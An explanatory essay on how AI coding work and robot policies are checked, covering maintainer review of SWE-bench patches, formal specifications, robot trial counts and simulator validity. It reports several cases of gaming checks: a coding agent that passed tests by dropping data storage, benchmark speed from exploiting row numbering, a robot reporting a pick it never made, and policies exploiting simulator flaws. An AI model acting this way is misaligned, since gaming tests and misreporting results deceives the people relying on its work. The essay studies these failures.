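METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human judgment. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all the hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none ready to merge into the project.

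Four of those 15 patches had passed every test. One of the four still got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's code could still save time.

The reviewers in the larger study were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR (2026) had four of them review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified bugs. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches.

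METR adjusted for this strictness, so a model scores 50 percent if the maintainers accept 34 percent of its patches. On that scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the bug or broke other parts of the program, and better tests might have caught these failures.

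Human review is also a noisy check. Maintainers look at much more than tests cover, but they approved only 68 percent of the patches that their own projects had already accepted. A test gives nearly the same result every time, which makes it easier to train on, even though it measures less of what people want.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best. METR's *Notes*, a list that runs to November 2026, contains no repeat of the study with newer models.

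In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of the changes people now propose to his project involve AI. He writes that AI fixes have improved over the past year, from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right.

Another way to judge code is to track whether it needs fixing after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined merged changes from the first half of 2025 and found that 3.7 percent of 2,012 changes by AI agents needed a fault fixed within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of 4,063 changes by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Lighter review may be part of the cause, since earlier research found no record of human review for 61 percent of agents' changes. Most fixes to agents' code came from the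 same agent that had written it.

### Better tests and what they cost

Developers could respond to these results by writing more tests, but stricter tests also reject more good code. The 90-patch sample contained 60 patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stronger set, and 30 that passed both. Examining each patch showed that eight of the 60 were correct and three of the 30 were wrong. Seven of the eight had failed because a test required some detail of the official fix, such as the wording of a message, that was not in the bug report. The three wrong patches mishandled an input that neither set of tests included.

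According to OpenAI, the tests are too strict because people wrote them to confirm one particular fix, not to define what every acceptable fix must do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) cited flawed tests and contamination, meaning that models had already seen benchmark material in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark that avoids public code by using private programs licensed from companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8 percent of attempts, though the benchmark has only ten tasks.

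Tests can cover some of what maintainers look for. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that reviewers raised, such as compatibility with existing code, into separate automatic tests. Many patches that fixed the bug failed these tests. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks that measures whether a patch is good enough to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers behavior, style and project conventions.

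Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81 percent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. But each task took 40 hours to build, so the full set of 150 took about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

### The database that stopped storing data

Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes a test for them. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The new version was useless, but it passed its tests.

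Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault like this. A typical test saves a record and reads it back a moment later, which works even if the database keeps the record only in temporary memory. To catch the fault, a test would have to restart the database and then look for the record. Writing to permanent storage also takes time, so a version that skips this step scores better on speed. The same specification gap leads to reward hacking in training, but here it appeared in ordinary engineering work.

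Vague goals cause similar trouble. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, recalls an experiment from early 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was repeatedly told to "write better code". The code got faster, but the model also added many useless features. With newer models, measured goals and explicit constraints, Woolf obtained programs 2 to 20 times faster, depending on the field.

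### Writing down what a program should do

A formal proof can cover every input, but it only establishes what its specification states. A reasonable specification for the median function is that at least half of the numbers in the list are no greater than the result, and at least half are no smaller. The faulty function satisfies this for every list that isn't empty. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of the 2.5 the user wanted, but three of the numbers are no greater than 3 and two are no smaller. A proof assistant would rightly accept a proof that the function meets the specification. The specification also allows the function to rearrange the caller's list.

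Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this kind of problem is now the main obstacle. They work at Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, and think AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the harder task is now deciding what to prove. For a queue that several parts of a program use at once, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations nothing may interrupt. To show what careful work can achieve, they cite seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input, but experts spent years on that specification.

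The proof may also be about the wrong program. Proof assistants work on a mathematical model of the code, and if an AI system writes that model, it may leave out an error case or simplify how the data is stored. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a system that keeps several computers' records in agreement. Claude returned essentially a textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

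Developers can narrow this gap by using a program with fixed rules to translate the code into a model. Fixing one faulty rule then corrects every translation that used it. Developers can also run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some errors with little effort, but it doesn't prove that the two always agree.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains why such errors matter. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the test that exposes it, but a formal proof makes a claim about all cases, so one mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover may invalidate it. Humans therefore need to review everything the proof rests on, though not the proof itself. Even seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, had bugs after extensive review by experts. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally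 verified" software a thousandfold, far beyond what experts can review as carefully.

Keles therefore wants people to name the specific properties they have proved rather than call a whole program formally verified. He also favors proving properties of the compiled program, which is what the computer runs. This avoids having to trust the compiler or model each programming language separately, although the proof still relies on a model of the machine.

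### Bugs found and risks taken

Formal methods can be useful even if the formal model of a program is imperfect. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a toolkit for building AI agents. A few short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that appeared only when operations happened in an unexpected order. This didn't prove the toolkit was correct. But developers can usually identify false alarms caused by a faulty formal model by trying to reproduce the bug in the real program.

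Lorica makes the bolder argument that proofs could speed up AI programming by letting agents try changes that engineers would consider too risky. His example is lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. Its central requirement is that compressing and then decompressing any data must return exactly the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

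Keles's objection is weaker here because a person can read that requirement quickly, though the definitions behind it still need review. A similar requirement for the database, a proof that every saved record survives a restart, would have blocked the agent's shortcut, but only if someone had thought to include it.

A proof of correctness also doesn't make a speed benchmark trustworthy. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog, discusses GenDB-V, a Cornell system in which AI agents build database programs and then formally verify them. Some of the programs' speed came from code that exploited how a standard benchmark numbers its rows. The code gave correct answers on any database, but this trick made it fast only on data numbered that way.

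### What remains costly to check

Maintainability is hard to test because it depends on how much work the next developer will have when they change the code, perhaps years later. Automatic tools can measure the code's length and repetition, but they can't measure that future work directly. A 30-day record of fixes covers only the start of that period.

Security is hard to check for a different reason. Tests can cover known attacks, and a proof can rule out every attack that its model describes, but an attacker may use something the model leaves out. Lorica notes that a verified compression library might preserve data perfectly and still have security vulnerabilities.

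Whether a program suits its users is often a matter of judgment. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion". There is probably no formula for prominence, though an AI agent could catch many obvious failures. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify an engine precisely, but a seat's comfort depends on taste and on who sits in it.

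Matsakis suggests having the agent record why it thinks such a requirement is satisfied, along with the code and tests it relied on. An automatic check then confirms that the record exists and that the code and tests haven't changed since. The check doesn't assess the reasoning, but people or better models can review it later. Matsakis points out that developers won't bother with a proof that costs more than the mistake it would prevent, so much software will probably continue to rely on tests and judgments of this kind.

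Software falls between formal proof and physical work in how verifiable it is. Passing a set of tests guarantees much less than a checked proof does, but tests can give more guidance along the way. In an earlier essay, Keles uses factoring to show that a model may learn very little from a perfect check. Multiplying the proposed primes shows whether they are the factors of a number, but a wrong product doesn't help find the right ones. A faulty program, by contrast, can earn partial credit for the tests it passes.

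Software is easier to verify than physical work mainly because a developer can copy a program and its test conditions almost exactly. Someone training a robot in a real kitchen can't copy the kitchen, and has no exact mathematical description of it to use in a proof.

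## What does it take to check a robot's work?

Testing whether a robot can cap a pen takes equipment, time and several people, even though anyone can see whether the cap is on. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes pen capping in a benchmark of 18 physical tasks for two-armed robots. Most of the policies tested are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each policy gets ten attempts at each task.

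### Capping a pen, from setup to reset

One full cycle goes like this:

1. Setup: a person puts the pen and cap in a prescribed position. A screen lays a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera view, and the person moves the objects until the two match.
2. Attempt: the policy moves the arms, and the person can stop them from a touchscreen if something goes wrong.
3. Recording: cameras film the attempt.
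4. Judgment: three people score the attempt separately, without knowing which policy made it. They give credit for the result and for steps completed along the way, and the final score is the average of the three.
5. Reset: the person returns the objects to their starting positions so that the next attempt can begin.

A rigid frame keeps the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions, because small changes in any of them can affect the result.

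The movement can be quick. People controlling the arms remotely to record demonstrations took about 36 seconds per attempt, averaged over all 18 tasks. Most of the labor is in setting up and scoring the attempts. Testing ten policies took 1,800 attempts, with 1,800 setups and 5,400 scores. Chen and colleagues kept the set of physical tasks small because of safety, hardware costs, the time each attempt takes and the effort of resetting. Each policy made only 180 physical attempts, compared with at least 2,100 in the benchmark's simulated tests.

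Each of the ten policies failed to cap the pen in all ten of its attempts, while human operators using the same arms always succeeded. Rewarding only complete success would have provided no training signal from those 100 attempts. The partial scores contain some information, since the best policy averaged 10 points out of 100 and several scored zero.

Failures are also more serious in robotics than in software. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, point out that any failed attempt may damage the robot, the objects or the surroundings. Reinforcement learning adds to the danger because the policy has to try movements that nobody has shown to be safe. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a June 2026 report from Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses, describes collisions and large forces as routine during training. Humanoid's robots measure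 the force at the wrist. If it gets too high, the robot stops and replays its recent movements in reverse to pull the arm away. The attempt ends without a reward, so the policy gradually learns to avoid using too much force.

Resetting a task between attempts also takes a lot of work. The roboticist Chris Paxton writes in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that he has put everything back by hand many times. Some tasks can nearly reset themselves. In the online game *balltoss*, strangers control three real robot arms that throw balls up a slope, and the slope presumably brings the balls back. Players get 4.5 minutes, followed by 30 seconds for the arms to reset, but a person still has to repair the arms when they break. Other tasks have to be undone, such as capping a pen. Developers could train the robot to uncap the pen, but then they would have a second skill to check, and a failure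 at either one would leave the robot stuck.

### Sensors, people and trained judges

A robot's built-in sensors provide the fastest check. They measure joint angles, how far the gripper has closed and sometimes the force on the arm. If the gripper closes completely, for example, it is holding nothing. In one of Humanoid's tasks, a robot picks steel bearing rings out of a bin and puts them on a conveyor. The company used reinforcement learning only for the picking stage, which was the hard part and could be rewarded automatically.

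Sensors give much less information about the pen. The arm can detect that it pushed the two parts together, but the cap might be crooked or on the wrong end. A robot can also be wrong about whether it succeeded. When Humanoid tested robots that hand objects to people, one kind of failure was a robot reporting a pick it had not made.

People can judge almost any result they can see, but someone must first decide what counts as success. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name that the company Physical Intelligence trained to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. In the standard laundry test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts and stack it in a corner of the table within 200 seconds. A stricter version also required the collar to be centered and face up, so a fold that passed the standard test could fail the stricter one. Human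 raters scored each attempt on several qualities, and the researchers combined the scores into a single verdict of success or failure.

A trained success detector uses the video and the instruction to determine whether the robot succeeded, without a person. Karcini and colleagues list inferring success and progress from video as one of four components that robotics still lacks. The earlier example of the toy and the towel showed that a robot can learn much less from a trained detector than from a person.

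A detector can be good enough for training a robot and still measure its performance poorly. To see what happens as the robot improves, suppose a hypothetical detector wrongly accepts 5 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 5 percent of successes.

| True success rate | Real failures in 1,000 attempts | Real failures rejected | Successes wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
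| 50% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 99% | 10 | about 10 | about 50 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 98% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, with a J of 0.9, so its verdicts should still push training in the right direction on average. But for a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time, it would report a success rate of about 94 percent, and most of the "failures" it found would be successes. A person could review only the rejected attempts, about 59 in every 1,000. That would remove the false alarms but not the failures that the detector had accepted.

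### Rewards for progress

Assembling a box can take ten minutes, and judging only the final result doesn't show which movement went wrong. A progress reward scores the robot throughout the task. Amin and colleagues obtain one by training a second network, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many time steps remain before the robot succeeds.

Their reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value V of a situation is the total reward the network expects from there on, so if success is 400 steps away, V is −400. The advantage of a stretch of movement is

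A = reward during the stretch + V at its end − V at its start.

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps, and the robot works for 50. If the network then predicts 300 more, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, because the robot has saved 50 steps. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the network predicts 500 more, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 400 = −150. A good grasp can therefore earn credit even if the robot later ruins the fold, whereas in basic GRPO every token in an attempt shares one advantage.

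The policy then learns from both good and bad movements, each with a text label marking its advantage as positive or negative. In use, the policy is prompted for movements with a positive advantage. But the scheme depends on the human verdicts at the end of each attempt, because the value function learned from them what progress looks like.

Developers can also write progress rewards by hand, but these are easier to exploit. A robot rewarded for bringing the cap close to the pen might learn to hold it there forever. Humanoid avoids detailed rewards for this reason, and because they often require information that is hard to get outside a simulator, such as an object's exact position. Its robots earn a reward for completing the task and lose some for errors that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, which encourages speed. Like Physical Intelligence,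 Humanoid trains a second network to estimate value, and found that it was not hard to train the network to do this accurately.

### Learning on real robots

Reinforcement learning on real robots now produces large gains in days, but it starts from policies that already work fairly well. Physical Intelligence trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the task itself, before starting rounds of practice.

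For T-shirts and shorts, the company collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Success passed 90 percent after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50 percent over both rounds. For boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which an expert could take over to correct it. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, when the robot folded and labeled boxes successfully about 90 percent of the time. If the training attempts had the same time limits as the tests, a round took at most 17 robot-hours for the laundry and 160 for the boxes.

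Practice helped most with making espresso and a more varied laundry task. The robots completed more than twice as many of these tasks per hour, and failures fell by about half. Practice also corrected a specific fault in the strict collar test, where each attempt began with the shirt in a position that often led the original policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

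Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not fully autonomous, because people still label the results, correct some of the attempts and reset the scene. Humanoid describes training around the clock, with these results:

| Task | Robot time | Success before | Success after | Completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings | about 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings |
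| Handing over a bottle | about 3 days | 80% | 98% | up 85% |
| Lifting a tote (a storage bin) | about 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes |

The ring task's success rate is low because it counts individual grasps, and the robot can try again after a failed one. In Humanoid's tests of this task, an operator never had to step in. Practicing only on bottles also helped the policy with other objects. It handed over 40 percent more snack cans and 13 percent more soft bags per hour.

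The tote figures appear to leave out resetting. The average attempt time fell from 22.9 to 12.8 seconds, and the hourly totals are almost exactly what those times and the success rates would give if each attempt began as soon as the last one ended. Leaving out resets is reasonable for a factory, where the next tote may already be waiting. During practice, someone or something has to put the tote back, and this takes up a larger share of the time as the robot gets faster. With a 20-second reset, as in the toy example, the faster policy would make about 110 attempts an hour instead of 281, and the slower one 84 instead of 157.

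Humanoid also found that the difficulty of a physical task can change over time. In one training run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 only because the surroundings had become easier. The company could tell because it had also been running the original policy, unchanged, in about a tenth of the attempts, and that policy's reward had risen just as much. Humanoid therefore measures every gain against an old policy running at the same time, a precaution software teams seldom need.

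Both companies chose their own tasks and did their own testing. Outside researchers are also working on real-robot practice. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* ("find what you can't do", 2026) covers FIND, an agent-based framework for vision-language-action models that improve themselves in real conditions. Chen and colleagues independently tested π0.5, an earlier, related model from Physical Intelligence, after training it on 100 demonstrations of each task without reinforcement learning. It was the best of the ten policies, yet it succeeded in only 12.8 percent of its physical attempts. Its success rate ranged from 60 percent at stacking bowls to zero at capping the pen. This doesn't contradict the companies' results, which came from other tasks and much more practice, but a 98 percent success rate at one task is clearly a poor guide to performance on another.

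### How many trials are enough?

A success rate from a few trials is only a rough estimate. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a robot succeeds in 15 of 30 trials, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.18, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent.

Many papers use even fewer trials. *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a post about the robot benchmark PhAIL, criticizes papers on vision-language-action models for often reporting only 10 to 25 attempts per task. It compares the gap between 47 and 53 percent over 20 tries to winning a coin flip. Detecting a real difference of that size with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 1,100 trials of each policy. The ten failures at capping the pen are also weaker evidence than they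 look, because a policy with a true success rate of 25 percent would still fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18.

More trials don't help much if the test is poor. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers also report the exact conditions, use several measures besides the success rate and describe how the robot failed. The type of failure matters because two robots that each succeed 90 percent of the time are not equally useful if one drops a towel when it fails and the other drops a glass.

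Industrial users want failures to be very rare. Humanoid's target is 99.9 percent success, because its robots are supposed to repeat a task thousands of times a day. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 480 trials a day, the pace of a test rig at the robotics company XDOF, that takes more than six days. If the robot fails once, the test needs about 4,700 trials, or almost ten days.

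The length of the task matters as much as the number of trials. Humanoid's robot could lift 3,000 totes in about 11 hours, not counting resets. Assembling 3,000 boxes at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or three weeks without a break.

Humanoid says it has "line of sight" to 99.9 percent because, in one training run, the real robot's success rate followed the same curve as in simulation, where the rate later reaches 100 percent. This is a reason to expect further improvement, but it can't replace the trials. Going from 98.9 to 99.9 percent means removing ten of every eleven remaining failures, and those may come from rare events that a simulation leaves out.

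### Why better robots are harder to test

As a robot improves, it takes longer to find out whether the latest change helped. Suppose a new version fails half as often as the old one. The table shows roughly how many trials each version needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and how long it takes to test both at 480 trials a day.

| Failure rate, old and new | Trials of each version | Time to test both |
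|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | under 6 hours |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 2 days |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 10 days |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 14 weeks |

During a 14-week test, parts wear and conditions change, so the robot may be different by the end. Developers may also have produced several newer versions by then, each of which needs its own test.

In a December post on robot evaluation, Paxton (2026) writes that robotics is progressing very quickly, but that it is hard to get a good signal on what is working. He quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a recent workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to get once models are doing fairly well. Paxton also thinks that better models make new kinds of evaluation possible. For example, speed becomes a useful test once a policy can reliably cap a pen.

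Evaluators can save trials by comparing policies directly. RoboArena has volunteers run pairs of policies and ranks the policies by the results, much as chess ratings rank players. Paxton argued in his earlier post that such tournaments suit robotics because they need fewer expensive tests. But the tournaments depend on volunteers finishing their assigned evaluations, and his *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that they often didn't. RoboArena now marks models that have few results. A ranking also shows only which policy is better, not how often the robot will fail, which a factory manager needs to know.

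Sharing robots is another approach. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments. At the toy example's 44 attempts an hour, that is 440,000 attempts, or about 3,100 per environment. If one policy used all of them and never failed, that would be just enough to show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000 in every environment.

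RoboColosseum plans to publish every attempt, including the failures. O'Shei values the failures most, because a policy trained only on successful demonstrations hasn't learned what to do after an object slips. But good robots produce few failures, and a policy that failed once in 1,000 attempts would add only about 440 over the 10,000 hours. This is one reason developers want to run most of their attempts in simulation or in a model that predicts video.

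## Can physics simulators make robot tasks cheap to check?

A physics simulator is a program that computes motion and contact from written equations. It stores the position and speed of every object, calculates the forces between them, advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second, and repeats. Because the positions are numbers in memory, a program can read a cup's exact position without a camera or a person. It can reset the task by loading the starting numbers again, and no real objects are damaged when the robot drops the cup.

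Simulators can also run many attempts at once. The newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* notes that a single graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots. The real arm in the toy-and-towel example made 44 attempts an hour. One simulated arm moving at normal speed, with no wait for resets, would make 60, and a thousand such arms would make 60,000. Policies that use cameras are slower to simulate because the computer has to draw every image. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, simulated one robot with camera images about seven times faster than real time on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, one simulated arm would make about 420 attempts an hour.

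### A test for a cup on a shelf

In a simulator, a success test can be a few lines of code:

```python
def success(cup, shelf):
    return (shelf.left < cup.x < shelf.right
            and shelf.front < cup.y < shelf.back
            and abs(cup.lowest - shelf.top) < 0.005)
```

The cup passes if its center is between the shelf's edges and its lowest point is within 5 millimeters of the surface. A policy can satisfy this by holding the cup against the shelf and never letting go, or by leaving it on its side. It can also slide the cup across the shelf and off the other end, if the program stops the attempt as soon as the cup passes. A better test also requires the cup to be upright, touching only the shelf, and still for a full second. Each added condition takes one more line of code in a simulator, but might take another sensor on a real robot.

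An untrained policy will almost never pass the test, so developers often add a reward for progress. Let d be the distance in meters from the cup to its place on the shelf. One tempting rule pays for every bit of distance gained:

reward at each step = max(0, d before − d after), plus 1 for success.

If the cup starts 0.8 meters away, putting it on the shelf earns 1.8. But moving it 10 centimeters closer and 10 centimeters back, 30 times over, earns 3, because moving away costs nothing. A policy trained this way may learn to wave the cup around. Removing the "max" makes each retreat cost as much as the advance earned. The progress rewards then add up to

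Σ (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = starting distance − final distance,

which can't exceed 0.8 however the robot moves.

Programmers can fix loopholes like these once they notice them. Stopping a policy from exploiting the simulated physics is harder. Simulators save time by using simplified shapes to detect collisions, and the simplified shape of a mug may fill in the hole in its handle. A policy could learn to lift the mug by pinching that solid patch, which is empty space on a real mug. The success test would correctly record that the simulated mug was on the shelf. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that policies can do very well in simulation just by exploiting such inaccuracies. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the related example of a success test that accepts a part inserted in a way that would not hold.

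The perfect check is also unavailable once the policy runs on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards may depend on facts a real robot can't observe, such as exact collisions. Developers then need sensors, people or trained judges again.

### Why simulated success may not carry over

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a real robot. The table lists some of the causes that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, with what might happen to the cup in each case.

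| Cause | Common simplification | Possible result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Fixed values, often guessed | A wet cup slips out of the gripper |
| Contact | Objects touch at a few points | A grip that held in simulation twists loose |
| Soft materials | Objects keep their shape | A paper cup buckles |
| Sensors | Clean images with simple random noise | Glare hides the edge of the cup |
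| Delays | Motors respond at once | The arm overshoots the shelf |

Small errors in a simulator can make a policy fail on a real robot. If an arm moves at half a meter per second and responds a tenth of a second late, it travels 5 centimeters too far. Errors in friction can also cause failure. Two fingers that each press with force F can hold a weight of up to 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the policy can learn to press with 3 newtons, which supports up to 3 newtons of weight. If the real cup is smoother and μ is 0.3, the same grip supports only 1.8 newtons and the cup falls.

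Domain randomization addresses this by varying the simulator's values between attempts. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.8, a policy that can't detect slipping has to press with about 7.4 newtons to hold every cup, and it will then hold the real one too. Developers can also vary mass, lighting, colors and delays. Scheuch (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers on legged robots and found that domain randomization was the dominant approach.

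Randomization has a drawback, since a grip of 7.4 newtons may crush a paper cup. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* compares a policy trained this way to an athlete who trains on every terrain and loses to the local specialist on each. The alternative is system identification, where engineers measure the real robot and its surroundings and set the simulator to match. Neither method helps if the simulator uses the wrong kind of equation, because no friction value will make a cup modeled as rigid buckle. For those cases, Aljalbout and colleagues describe training a neural network on real recordings to correct the simulator's predictions.

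### Why walking worked before handling objects

Walking became reliable before manipulation, although researchers worked on both at the same time. Stanford's *Sim-to-Real Transfer Reading List* includes 2018 papers on four-legged walking and on Dactyl, OpenAI's system for controlling a robot hand. Dactyl learned in randomized simulations, and by 2019 it could manipulate a Rubik's Cube without training on real data. The randomization ranges widened automatically as the policy succeeded. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time from moderate scrambles and 20 percent of the time from the hardest ones.

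Training in simulation taught four-legged robots to walk robustly on difficult ground, and later worked for two-legged robots too. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how the company Figure collected years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours in 2025. Figure's real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes".

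One reason is that "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado of the robotics company Bracket Bot puts it, so it is easy to simulate. A hammer moves in the hand, so a simulator has to get all the forces between hammer and hand right. Lee thinks most valuable robot tasks are more like hammering, and that nobody can yet simulate a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train a robot in the simulation.

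Walking also needs less information from sensors that are hard to simulate. A lecture from Stanford (2026) describes a common method with two policies. A "teacher" trains in simulation with exact knowledge of the terrain, friction and contacts. A "student" then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings, which a real robot also has. These readings change when a foot slips, so the robot can adjust without seeing the ground.

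A robot hand usually needs a camera to reach for a cup. In TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, Nikita Rudin of Flexion Robotics says that visual inputs add noise and make transfer from simulation to real robots much harder. He also considers walking, the best case for simulation, far from solved.

### How to test a simulator

A simulator is useful for checking policies only if success in it predicts success on real robots. To find out, researchers run the same policies in both. Suppose four policies get these results:

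| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% |
| C | 55% | 35% |
| D | 90% | 70% |

The simulated rates are 10 to 20 points too low, but they rise and fall with the real ones. The Pearson correlation (r) between them is 0.99, where 1 means a perfect rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. The simulator makes one ranking mistake, putting B ahead of C.

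Li and colleagues introduced a second measure for such mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it considers the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real performance. It then averages these values over all policies. B and C differ by 0.05 in reality and the other two policies are ranked correctly, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.025. Misranking two policies therefore raises the MMRV only slightly if they perform almost equally well in reality, and much more if one is far better.

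Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for policies trained on real robots. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements accurately. Across six policies and three kinds of tasks with a Google robot, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.924 and an average MMRV of 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how well a policy predicts the movements in recorded demonstrations, had an r of only 0.308.

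The robot arm's appearance mattered a great deal. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colors, but it succeeded 29.3 percent of the time after Li and colleagues recolored the arm to match the real one. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than another policy's, as the simulation results had suggested it would.

Recent results are similar for simple objects. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs real scenes in simulation and reports an r of 0.98 for putting a block in a bowl and 0.99 for packing fruit, with an MMRV of zero on both. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. But *DREAM* compared only three policies, and a random ranking of three would be right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) does not calculate correlations for single tasks because even four methods per task give unstable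 results.

Soft objects are harder to simulate. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the widely used simulator IsaacLab had an r of only 0.237 for threading a rope through a clip. Two incomplete versions of the paper's own simulator, each missing either color matching or physics tuning, reached 0.714 and 0.832. Rope can evidently be simulated, but a standard simulator may be nearly useless for it.

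A simulator can also predict task success well but safety violations poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in four matched simulated and real settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task completion but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of violation still occurred in both, such as one policy knocking over an object before opening a drawer. A developer could use such a simulator to discover that a robot knocks things over, but not to estimate how often.

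Running more simulated trials doesn't remove these errors. With 2,000 trials, the random error in a success rate of about 50 percent is about 2 percentage points. But a simulator that underestimates the success rate by 10 points will still do so after a million trials.

### From a real scene to a simulation and back

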